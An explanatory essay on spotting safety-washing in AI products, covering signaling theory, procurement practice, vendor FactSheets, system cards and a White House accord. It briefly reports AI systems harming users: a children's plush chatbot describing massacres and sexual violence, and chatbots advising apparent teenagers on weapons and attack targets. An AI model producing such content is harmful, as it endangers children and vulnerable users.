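# How Buyers and Policymakers Can Tell Substantive AI Safety Products from Safety-Washing

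## What is safety-washing, and why is it hard for a buyer to see?

Safety-washing means presenting a product, a company or a piece of research as making artificial intelligence (AI) safer when the evidence does not support it. The person presenting it may be lying, careless or self-deceived. The term comes from "greenwashing", which means making a company or its goods look less harmful to the environment than they are. A safety claim is any statement that an AI system is safe, or that a product or practice makes one safer. Safety-washing matters most to people who must act on safety claims they cannot check themselves, such as a hospital procurement officer choosing a chatbot or a legislator deciding whether an industry can police itself.

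Adam Scholl proposed the term "safety-washing" in 2022 to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scholl modeled it on greenwashing, using the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them, but took the claim from a single critical book and warned that it might mislead. Scholl expected more people to describe their projects as alignment work, whether or not they were, as the field drew more money and attention. Scholl also conceded that greenwashing often does some good, since hotel signs about reusing towels probably save water and sincere people put some of them up. Scholl may have popularized the term rather than coined it, since one reader recalled hearing it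 often among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

Lizka Vaintrob's 2023 essay listed ways a company might safety-wash. It can pick whichever approach to safety suits it, or say "safety" and mean other qualities the public wants, such as an absence of bias. It can set up a safety team, show the team to journalists and give it little power. It can also spread the idea that worries about AI are crazy. A company can do most of this without making a false statement. Vaintrob was partly concerned that a company that wins approval with the label has less reason to do the expensive work. A reader objected that reducing bias is safety work, and that the term could be used to attack anyone with different priorities, since nobody knows for certain what the right approach to safety is.

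*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) added a technical variant, in which a developer passes off a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer could market a method that improves a model's reasoning as one that improves its adherence to human values, on the grounds that people prefer correct reasoning. *Safetywashing* (2024) gave the term "safety-washing" a statistical meaning.

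### Three things that sellers call safe

A safety product is a tool or service sold to make AI safer, such as a content filter, a monitor, a testing service or a governance platform. A school district might buy a filter marketed as stopping a chatbot from discussing self-harm with pupils. The district needs to know how many dangerous replies reach pupils with the filter on and with it off. Certification is also a safety product. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which considers certificates for AI programs that act on a user's behalf, warns that a certifier may be incompetent, captured or useless. It gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites for privacy.

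With ordinary AI products, by contrast, safety is only a selling point, since nobody buys them to make AI safer. The Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a talking plush cat, was advertised as offering "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" to children as young as three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reported that NBC News testers heard it describe massacres and gang rape in graphic detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to pull the toy from their online stores after NBC contacted them. The relevant evidence for such a claim is how the toy behaves with a child over the length of time a child would actually play with it.

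Developers also make promises about their own conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework under which they will test new models for dangerous capabilities and hold back any model that crosses a threshold. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critique from the anonymous blog The AI Downside, points out that each company writes its own thresholds, grades its own compliance and can revise its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such policies, says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seem to put releasing a model first when it conflicts with a commitment. That is a critic's reading, but the right test is whether a company keeps its promise when doing so is expensive.

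Some promises are easier for outsiders to check than others. Neely (2026) summarises one that Anthropic made in October 2026 in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. Under it, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is free to publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Outsiders can at least see whether METR publishes the assessments.

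Buyers make a mistake when they treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. A developer may keep every promise in its framework while a toy company uses the developer's model to build a frightening product. A filter may work well in tests even though the company that makes it breaks its promises about what it releases.

### Fraud, honest error and the seller's motive

In safety-washing, the claim goes beyond the evidence when the seller makes it. Some safety-washing is also fraud, which requires a seller who knows the claim is false or doesn't care whether it is true, but much of it is not. An honest error is a claim that the evidence supported when the seller made it but that later turned out to be wrong. For example, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how researchers found a flaw in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than human players, that let amateurs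 beat it consistently. Anyone who had called KataGo close to unbeatable before then was mistaken, but its long record of play supported the claim.

"AI washing" is the related practice of companies exaggerating what their AI does. Fortune (2026) observed that some of the first cases resembled ordinary fraud allegations, with critics saying that the technology did not exist. Many disputes now concern whether real technology makes a meaningful difference to the business. Disputes over safety products tend to be of this second kind, such as when a filter exists and blocks some things but people disagree about how much it blocks.

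Vague language makes a charge of lying even harder to prove. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 safety documents from three large AI companies and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments while leaving it unclear who is accountable. This is an interpretation by scholars who are openly wary of corporate framing, and it does not measure how safe anything is. But it suggests why people who look for false sentences often find none, since a sentence that commits nobody to anything is very hard to prove false.

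Sincere people can also safety-wash, so a vendor's staff may believe everything in their brochure. *Safetywashing* describes "safety by association", in which work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is labelled as safety work by default. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, most organisations judge whether a measure reduces overall risk by intuition and appeals to authority.

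When deciding whether to buy, a buyer needs to ask whether the evidence supports the seller's claim, but does not need to settle whether the seller meant to mislead. Proof of motive is in internal messages that no customer sees before signing, and a filter that lets dangerous replies through exposes the same pupils whether its maker is dishonest or sincerely believes in it. Motive does matter to a court, and to a buyer judging how far to trust the seller's next answer.

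### A quality that stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying but has to drink a wine to judge its quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for goods that are harder to judge, and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish two later definitions. Under one, buyers can tell whether their problem has gone away but not whether they bought the right remedy. For example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again but never learns whether it needed the new part. Under the other, buyers know what they want but find it expensive to judge what they got, even after purchase, as with tuna from a dolphin-friendly boat, which looks the same on the plate as any other tuna.

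AI safety has both problems. The school district does not know how strong a filter it needs and cannot see how the filter performed in conversations nobody read. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) repeats the folk advice that car owners should ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. A safety vendor has no such part to hand over, because an accident that did not happen leaves nothing to inspect.

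Sellers seem to treat uninformed buyers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. This is consistent with exploitation but doesn't prove it, since doctors may just like surgery less than their patients do.

Nor does shopping around solve the problem. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter set up a laboratory market with 936 participants and varied four conditions:

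- whether sellers had to supply quality good enough for the buyer's need (liability);
- whether sellers could charge only for the quality they supplied (verifiability);
- whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- whether buyers could choose among several sellers.

Liability had a large effect on efficiency, while verifiability had at most a small one. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers often supplied too little and the market became no more efficient. A laboratory game differs greatly from a public tender, but the same mechanism applies. If bidders compete on price and nobody can see quality, an inadequate filter is the cheapest one to offer.

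The harms are also rare, so most days pass without a disaster whether or not the safety product works, and a customer's good experience is weak evidence that it does. Some faults appear only under conditions that a buyer is unlikely to reproduce. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven AI toys for its 2026 holiday report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two whose safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A parent who tries such a toy for two minutes sees the filters at their most reliable. Other flaws can go unnoticed for years even when anyone can read the code, as happened with Heartbleed, a serious hole in a widely used encryption library.

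*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disclosure can repair such a market. Participants could hand decisions to AI systems from a pool that contained some "lemons", the economists' word for bad goods that look like good ones. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score. Participants who saw neither score relied on AI too little when lemons were scarce and too much when they were common, and they learned little over ten rounds. Showing only the accuracy score improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though the benefit shrank once lemons dominated the pool.

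That is good news for partial disclosure, with the large reservation that the labels were true because the experimenters wrote them. In the market for AI safety, much of the available information is self-report, which the seller wrote and nobody else checked. Erlei and colleagues note that providers gain by revealing what flatters them and hiding the rest.

### What makes a signal worth reading

A buyer who cannot observe a product's quality relies on signals, which are things the buyer can observe and takes as evidence of that quality. The standard theory comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains why an employer would pay more for an educated applicant whose ability the employer cannot see. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more. If it costs everyone the same, they all make the same choice about acquiring it, so the employer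 cannot use it to tell them apart.

In Spence's example, a Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II worker is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* but a Group II worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

- Group I stays away if the plain wage beats the higher wage less the cost: 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must exceed 1.
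- Group II gets educated if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2.

Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If the bar is below 1, Group I clears it too. If both groups had the same cost, *y*/2, no bar would separate them, because everyone would clear a bar below 2 and nobody would try to clear one above it.

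The same reasoning applies to sellers of AI safety. If any company can put a badge on its website for a fixed fee, the badge doesn't help buyers tell a substantive product from a safety-washed one. A demanding test that sellers cannot see in advance is more informative, because a seller whose claim is empty would have to build a working product to pass.

Signals can also lose their value when technology makes them easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, became common. Before, tailoring an application one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Better tailoring also predicted who would finish the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring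 fell sharply, and it no longer predicted success among the workers they hired. In a simulation of the earlier market without the written signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Those two percentages come from a model, but the signal's loss of value was observed in the platform's data. Much of what an AI vendor gives a buyer is also prose, including safety policies, risk assessments and answers to questionnaires, and language models now make these easy to draft.

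Other signals are more official. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. A system card is a developer's report on the tests, risks and limits of an AI model it releases. A certificate is a statement by some body that a product or organisation has met a named standard. A register is a list, often official, of what people have filed or declared. For each, Spence's question is how much more the signal would cost a seller whose product does not work.

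### How far a signal should move a buyer

A buyer can use Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much a signal should change their belief that a product is substantive. The buyer multiplies the prior odds that the product is substantive by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal appears with substantive products than with safety-washed ones, to get the updated odds.

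In an invented example, a market has 1,000 safety products, of which 300 are substantive and 700 are washed. A certain badge appears on 90% of the substantive products (270) and 80% of the washed ones (560). A buyer who picks at random from these 830 products has about a 33% chance of getting a substantive one, only slightly better than the 30% chance across the whole market, even though most substantive products carry the badge.

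Now suppose that 80% of substantive products pass a test and only 10% of washed ones do. Of 300 substantive products and 700 washed ones, 240 and 70 pass, so the chance that a passing product is substantive rises to 240 in 310, about 77%. The test is far more informative than the badge, even though fewer substantive products pass it than carry the badge, because so few washed products pass.

| Signal (all figures invented) | Share of substantive products with it | Share of washed products with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the product is substantive |
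|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Demanding test | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |
| The same test, once washed sellers learn to pass it | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 36% |
| One year without a serious incident | 100% | 90% | 1.1 | 32% |

The last row assumes that a safety-washed product would let through a serious incident in one year out of ten and that a substantive one would prevent them all. Even then, a year without a serious incident is slightly weaker evidence than the badge. Combining weak signals helps only a little. Three badges as weak as this one, each awarded on separate grounds, would raise the probability that the product is substantive to about 38%, and three based on the same paperwork would be hardly more informative than one.

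A buyer can learn more from a missing signal than from a present one. In the invented market, 30 substantive products and 140 washed ones lack the badge, so its absence lowers the chance that a product is substantive from 30% to about 18%. Its presence raises that chance by less. A buyer can reasonably drop products that lack an easily obtained badge, as long as having the badge does not become a reason to choose one.

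Real buyers rarely have percentages like these, so they have to guess how often washed products show a signal. The most useful clue is how hard it would be for a seller with no working product to get that signal. Buyers also need to revise their guess over time, because once a signal starts to win contracts, sellers of washed products have a reason to acquire it. The right ratio for a test may fall from 8 to 1.3 within a few years.

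## What do procurement officers look at when they judge a safety claim?

Procurement officers follow a set sequence of documents, scores and meetings, so a safety claim influences a purchase only if somebody has to read and judge it at one of those steps. They do not usually calculate likelihood ratios. Public buyers are spending large sums on AI. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025), UK government contracts for AI projects had reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in all of 2024.

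### From solicitation to signature

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and ended up with mostly larger cities. Employees of smaller cities more often felt behind, so the situation across the country is probably worse than the study shows.

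A full purchase begins when the city publishes a request for proposals, a document setting out what it needs. Vendors usually make their safety claims in their written replies, which city employees then score. One procurement specialist told the researchers about a past IT purchase in which ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met to compare scores and pick three vendors for live demonstrations. In a system like this, a safety claim earns points only if one of the city's criteria covers it, and evaluators mostly grade how well the vendor describes its product.

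IT departments often review software too. They check that it is secure, easy to use and set up, and compatible with the city's existing systems, but they assume that it does what its makers intended. An AI system can pass these checks and still give wrong answers, or work well on the vendor's data but badly on the city's. In many cities, the IT review was the only one that AI systems received.

The contract determines what the city can demand later. Employees of one city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that their contract entitled them to five support calls. When a vendor kept its system behind a paywall, the city had to sign before trying it, so staff had only the vendor's proposal and demonstration to go on. Once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, but cities often did not renegotiate. Vendors also did not reliably report how their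 systems performed in use. One city had to devise its own measures of whether its gunshot detector worked.

Many purchases skip most of these steps. Employees could buy cheap tools on a city purchasing card, sign up for free services, accept donations or adopt a contract that another government had negotiated. Johnson and colleagues conclude, from interviews rather than a count of purchases, that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways. One procurement director explained that spending limits are meant to sort projects by risk, but price is a poor guide to the danger of AI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans a predictive policing system for free, and an employee in one of the cities studied used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

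Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, in which IT staff assess a proposed system and can ask the vendor for changes. Vendors often disclosed little unless a city asked. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give residents false information. Cities that did ask often couldn't judge the answers. A privacy specialist whose department requests a model's R-squared, a statistic for how closely its predictions fit the data, asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Vendors also tested their systems on their own private data, which made it hard to compare vendors' figures.

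Other vendors refused to answer, often citing intellectual property. Some would not break down their accuracy figures by demographic group. A refusal is useful to a buyer who has the power to act on it. One IT director, whose city's policy required an AI review, turned down a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

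### What vendors write when a city asks

Some of these cities took their questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments that formed in 2023 and has grown to more than 600 public bodies. Its AI FactSheet contains 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed FactSheets, where officials can search for products. Vendors must complete a FactSheet to join.

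*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, along with interviews with nine people from vendors and ten public officials. Most of the vendors sold ordinary AI products, but one interviewee ran a one-person company selling a safety product, an AI governance platform. Two researchers separately scored the FactSheets on a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means partial information and 3 means substantive information.

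Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks for describing intended uses and limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Ten more FactSheets named a type of data, such as public government web pages or old permit files, but rarely stated which places or people the data covered. A city cannot tell from such answers whether the system was trained on data from similar places.

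Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, although the form asks for the system's current level. In 18 of those 21, the vendor mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. The FactSheets that did include results contained some figures, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell from that figure what questions the vendor used, or whether the wrong answers were trivial or dangerous. No vendor reported results on a public dataset. None got full marks, which required the vendor to give a test's method and results, say who had run it, and explain how the system would be retested after updates.

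Some vendors answered the question about performance with business figures. One cited a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time needed to write a report, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show that the reports are accurate. The form also asks about a vendor's strategy for responsible AI, but many vendors left that field blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was "in progress".

The interviews suggest why so much was missing. Many vendors treated the FactSheet as an advertisement, since the registry may be where a customer first sees their product, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some, particularly small companies without legal staff, also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain any information vendors gave a government. Others could not answer in full because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what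 data that company had used.

All of these reasons apply to substantive products as well as to safety-washed ones. A vendor that has tested its filter thoroughly may keep the details out of a public document to protect its methods, which leaves the same gap as if it had never tested the filter. A missing test result therefore does little to help a buyer tell the two apart, especially when more than half of vendors omit it. A completed form helps even less, since every vendor that joins the coalition has to submit one. A specific answer that a buyer could check would be the most informative, but the researchers found no complete answers on performance.

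### What officials do with the answers

The coalition's reviewers look mainly at whether a FactSheet is complete. They leave each government to judge whether the answers are accurate, and governments vary widely in their ability to do this. Officials often fall back on certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, or certificates of compliance with ISO standards. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that officials have no comparable certificate for a model's behaviour or bias. Some officials did not want technical detail. A finance specialist in one city, for example, cared only about how the AI would solve the problem.

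Kuehnert and colleagues still defend FactSheets as a way to start a conversation. An official can use even a vague answer to decide what to ask next. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, the official can ask what the reviewers do. One privacy specialist described a vendor that had done its best with the form because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it, and the two then worked on improving the system. The researchers see the main benefit as a relationship in which the vendor discloses more over time. They advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and cities to add evidence such as independent audits, pilots or tests of the system.

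This defence is persuasive for a city with expert staff and the authority to turn down a purchase. The seven-city interviews suggest that many officials lack one or the other, and they may never get more than a vague answer. A good relationship can also make it harder to reject a product. The researchers took part in the coalition's meetings as volunteers and shared their findings with its leaders, which gave them unusual access but may have made them sympathetic to the project.

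The scores may overstate how much vendors in general disclose, because every vendor in the study had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme. They may also understate it, because the rubric measures only what a vendor wrote down, and some vendors may share more in private. A low score means that an official who has only the FactSheet cannot tell whether the vendor tested its product or whether the product is safe.

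### Whether buyers have the skills and time

British buyers seem to have similar difficulties. In March 2026 techUK, a trade association for technology companies, held a half-day workshop for vendors, buyers, lawyers and consultants. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), techUK's summary of the workshop, reports that buyers rarely ask for model cards, which resemble system cards, largely because most cannot interpret them. It calls vendors' disclosures "largely inadequate" and AI washing "real and widespread". These criticisms are more credible because techUK has little reason to exaggerate the failings of the companies it represents. But the summary gives no figures, and some participants sell advice on AI governance, so they gain if buyers feel unprepared.

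Participants also described suppliers switching on AI features in products that customers had already bought, sometimes without telling them. In such cases nobody scores a proposal, and the buyer may never see a safety claim.

techUK's *UK GovTech Procurement Landscape 2025* (2025), an earlier survey, covers local government technology in general, not only AI. Just over 40 buyers and suppliers answered anonymously between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 20% of buyers took references before awarding a contract, and 55% did not consider a supplier's past performance with their own organisation at all. Some seemed to believe, wrongly, that the rules forbade them to exclude a supplier for poor past work. Among suppliers, 79% had been unable to demonstrate their product in more than half of the tenders they entered over the previous year. Price often made up more than half of a bid's score.

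Over 42% of the suppliers who responded had helped to draft part of the specification for a purchase they then bid on. That can be innocent, since buyers need to learn what the market offers, but it lets a seller influence the criteria for judging its own product. There were so few respondents that one person's answer changes a percentage by about five points, and techUK does not claim that the sample is representative. The figures suggest that such practices are common, but they are not a reliable estimate of how common.

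The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, attributes part of the problem to the guidance buyers receive. It reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy for a report on buying AI. According to *Procurement in AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Capsticks, the Institute concluded that these documents do not give local authorities a clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. Global Government Forum's *Buying AI* describes more than 50 overlapping terms across such guidance. An official who has to work out whether "fair", "ethical" and "responsible" are separate requirements will struggle to notice when a vendor has met only one.

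The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Spending wisely* (2024) also drew on conversations with people in government, technology companies and civil society. Buyers were unsure how AI works and what they could use it for, and a few powerful companies often dominated the market. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank calls for taskforce to tackle “significant” challenges* reported that the institute wanted a national taskforce, which could recommend training to help local buyers question suppliers' claims. Training would help the privacy specialist who could not interpret an R-squared value, but it would be less useful to an official when a dominant supplier declines to provide one.

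### What official rules ask for

The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) sensibly tell buyers to ask where a supplier's training data came from and what the model's limits are. Evaluators can look for evidence that the supplier has tested its model under a range of conditions and defined acceptable performance. They can also ask for the supplier's internal approach to AI ethics, with examples of how it has applied that approach. The examples are valuable because a supplier that has written a policy but never used it will have to invent them.

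But most of this evidence comes from the supplier. Buyers "can also consider" requiring independent audits, and the guidelines warn that suppliers' responses give only an indication of their general approach. They mention buying methods that let an organisation try a proof of concept before a system goes live, and they recommend testing throughout a system's life because some consequences appear only in use. A buyer would learn a good deal by following all the optional advice, but could meet the guidelines' firm requirements and choose a system without seeing any outside test of it.

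Later British documents also leave much to the buyer's discretion. The *Buyer's Guidance* from the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, refers buyers to the 2020 guidelines and a data-ethics checklist for suppliers. *PPN 017*, a UK Government policy note, says buyers "may wish" to require suppliers to declare if they will use AI to deliver a service that is not itself an AI product.

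US federal rules are more binding. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-26-04, applies to every large language model that a federal agency buys, apart from exceptions such as national security systems. It implements an executive order requiring models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, so it covers only part of what a vendor might mean by "safe". Agencies must request four things from each vendor:

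- a policy on acceptable uses of the product;
- a card describing the model, the system or its data;
- resources such as tutorials that help people use the product properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

If an agency thinks the planned use calls for it, it may ask for more, such as the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests and the vendor's benchmark scores. The memorandum does not require testing by anyone outside the company.

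*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) argues that this arrangement lets vendors evaluate themselves, and that they can satisfy it with generic documents because it sets no minimum level of detail. Merve Hickok's organisation had pressed the government to require independent evaluation of vendors' claims. Hickok reports that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and that the card for the later Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Complaints about bad outputs may also reach only the vendor. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the large developers already had contracts. By contrast, Hickok reads an earlier memorandum, M-25-22, as requiring independent evaluation.

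The memorandum is stronger than this criticism suggests in two respects. Agencies must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, and a determined official could use that duty to reject an empty card. The memorandum also directs agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so a vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. That risk makes a safety claim a more useful signal, because an empty one could be expensive for the vendor. But the penalty deters vendors only if someone is likely to discover the breach, and the minimum documents give an agency little help with that.

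Agencies can also go beyond the minimum. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, requires an impact assessment before most solicitations. It directs officers to include minimum accuracy thresholds in their solicitations, and systems must undergo validation testing before the department uses them. The letter mentions independent testing but does not specify who must carry out the validation, and the testing can take place after the contract is signed. The department has also exempted its management and operating contracts for now.

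In these studies and rules, the vendor writes, selects or pays for most of what a buyer sees. The table lists the main signals and what is known about who checks them.

| Signal | Who produces it | Whether anyone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | The vendor | The GovAI Coalition checks mainly that they are complete. Some officials ask follow-up questions. |
| References | Past customers, usually ones the vendor suggests | Only 20% of buyers in techUK's survey took references before award. |
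| Certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO | An outside auditor, whom the vendor usually pays | The auditor checks the company's practices, but generally not how its model behaves. |
| Policies and model cards | The vendor, or the developer of the underlying model | Often nobody. M-26-04 makes agencies request them but sets no minimum level of detail. |
| Test scores | Usually the vendor, on its own data | Rarely. No FactSheet in the Carnegie Mellon study reported results on a public dataset. |
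| Live demonstrations | The vendor | Evaluators watch, but the vendor usually chooses what to show. |
| Pilots | The buyer and the vendor together | The buyer's staff can, if they get access before signing and have the skills to measure the results. |

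## What do journalists and legislators rely on?

Journalists and legislators rely on what companies and critics publish and what experts tell them because, unlike procurement officers, they usually have no contract to withhold until a vendor answers their questions. Their mistakes still affect buyers, since a procurement officer may read about a product in the news before the first proposal arrives, and a legislator may accept a company's promise in place of a rule. Researchers have published little on how journalists or legislators judge AI safety claims, so the better evidence on their habits comes from older studies, several of them on other subjects.

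### How announcements become news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on a company's product, announcement or initiative. About a third of the people and organisations quoted or cited came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The articles date from the first eight months of 2018, before chatbots became a mass product and a political issue, so the proportions may well have changed.

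A news story based on an announcement can repeat the announcement's errors. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. A third of the releases overstated cause and effect, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81% also overstated cause and effect, compared with 18% of stories based on the other releases. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the errors, but the gap is hard to explain if reporters were checking the papers themselves. The researchers also found little sign that exaggerated releases received more coverage.

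Health reporters could check each press release against the peer-reviewed paper it was based on. When a company announces a safer chatbot, reporters often have nothing to check the claim against except another document that the company wrote.

Some newsrooms get round this by running tests. NBC News tested the talking plush cat, and CNN ran a larger set of tests with the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026), CNN and the Center ran hundreds of tests from accounts that appeared to belong to teenagers, asking about school attacks, assassinations and bombings. Eight of ten major platforms gave detailed advice on targets and weapons more than half the time. A campaign group has a reason to choose questions that chatbots will handle badly, so the rate may not reflect ordinary use. However, the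 chatbots' makers did not control the tests, and vendors' brochures don't provide a comparable figure.

### What a reporter can check in a system card

Most reporters on deadline don't have time for hundreds of tests, but they may have an hour to read a system card. They can do more in that hour than they might expect from the document's length.

A reporter can check whether a model has a card and search it for a topic. Merve Hickok needed no technical training to notice that the card for Grok 4.1 never mentions bias. The reporter can also compare the figure in the announcement with the one in the card, and see whether a test in the previous model's card is missing from the new one. If the developer's safety framework promised a test that the card doesn't report, the omission is newsworthy. If the card names an outside tester, the reporter can call and ask how long the tester had with the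 model and whether the developer could edit the findings.

The reporter has to take the rest on trust. Suppose a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, according to its card. The developer chose the requests, and its staff may have tried several sets and published the most flattering result. A reporter cannot see how hard the staff tried to make the model misbehave. A company can write "we found no serious risk" after testing a safe model thoroughly or after testing a dangerous one half-heartedly. A reporter also cannot easily confirm that the company tested the version it now sells.

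A careful reporter can still publish the 98% figure, as long as the story makes clear who measured it. Writing "the company's own tests found" instead of "the model is" lets readers know that the number is self-reported.

### What reaches a legislator

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with mayors and other officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they valued studies with larger samples more. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

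This is encouraging because it suggests that politicians will act on good evidence if they are shown it. But a reminder letter is cheap, a town can count the tax that comes in, and the researchers already had a sound result to share. Legislators who ask whether a chatbot is safe for children may find that nobody has sound evidence either way.

Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, wrote that much of what is known about how people interact with AI chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. One option Greene-Sanders gives Congress is to fund longer studies across several disciplines. *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study of chatbots for Virginia's legislature, recommends that legislators require companies to disclose more, partly to build the evidence base, and that they review the effects of any law they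 pass. Both proposals would take years to produce results, and legislators are already voting on AI bills.

Politics also affects which research legislators use. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) found that congressional committees cited more research, and more influential research, under Democratic control than under Republican control. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since staff can cite a paper to justify a decision they have already made. None of these studies examined how legislators weigh a company's claim that its AI is safe.

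### Promises made at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it contains four steps. Among other things, each company is to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

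Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other". Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also share a motive to keep the standard easy to meet.

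Legislators cannot use a signature on the accord to tell careful companies from careless ones, because all six companies signed and signing was as easy for a careless company as for a careful one. The external audits could be more informative, depending on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. Rugaber and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The text leaves room for future regulation, stating that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the meeting that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

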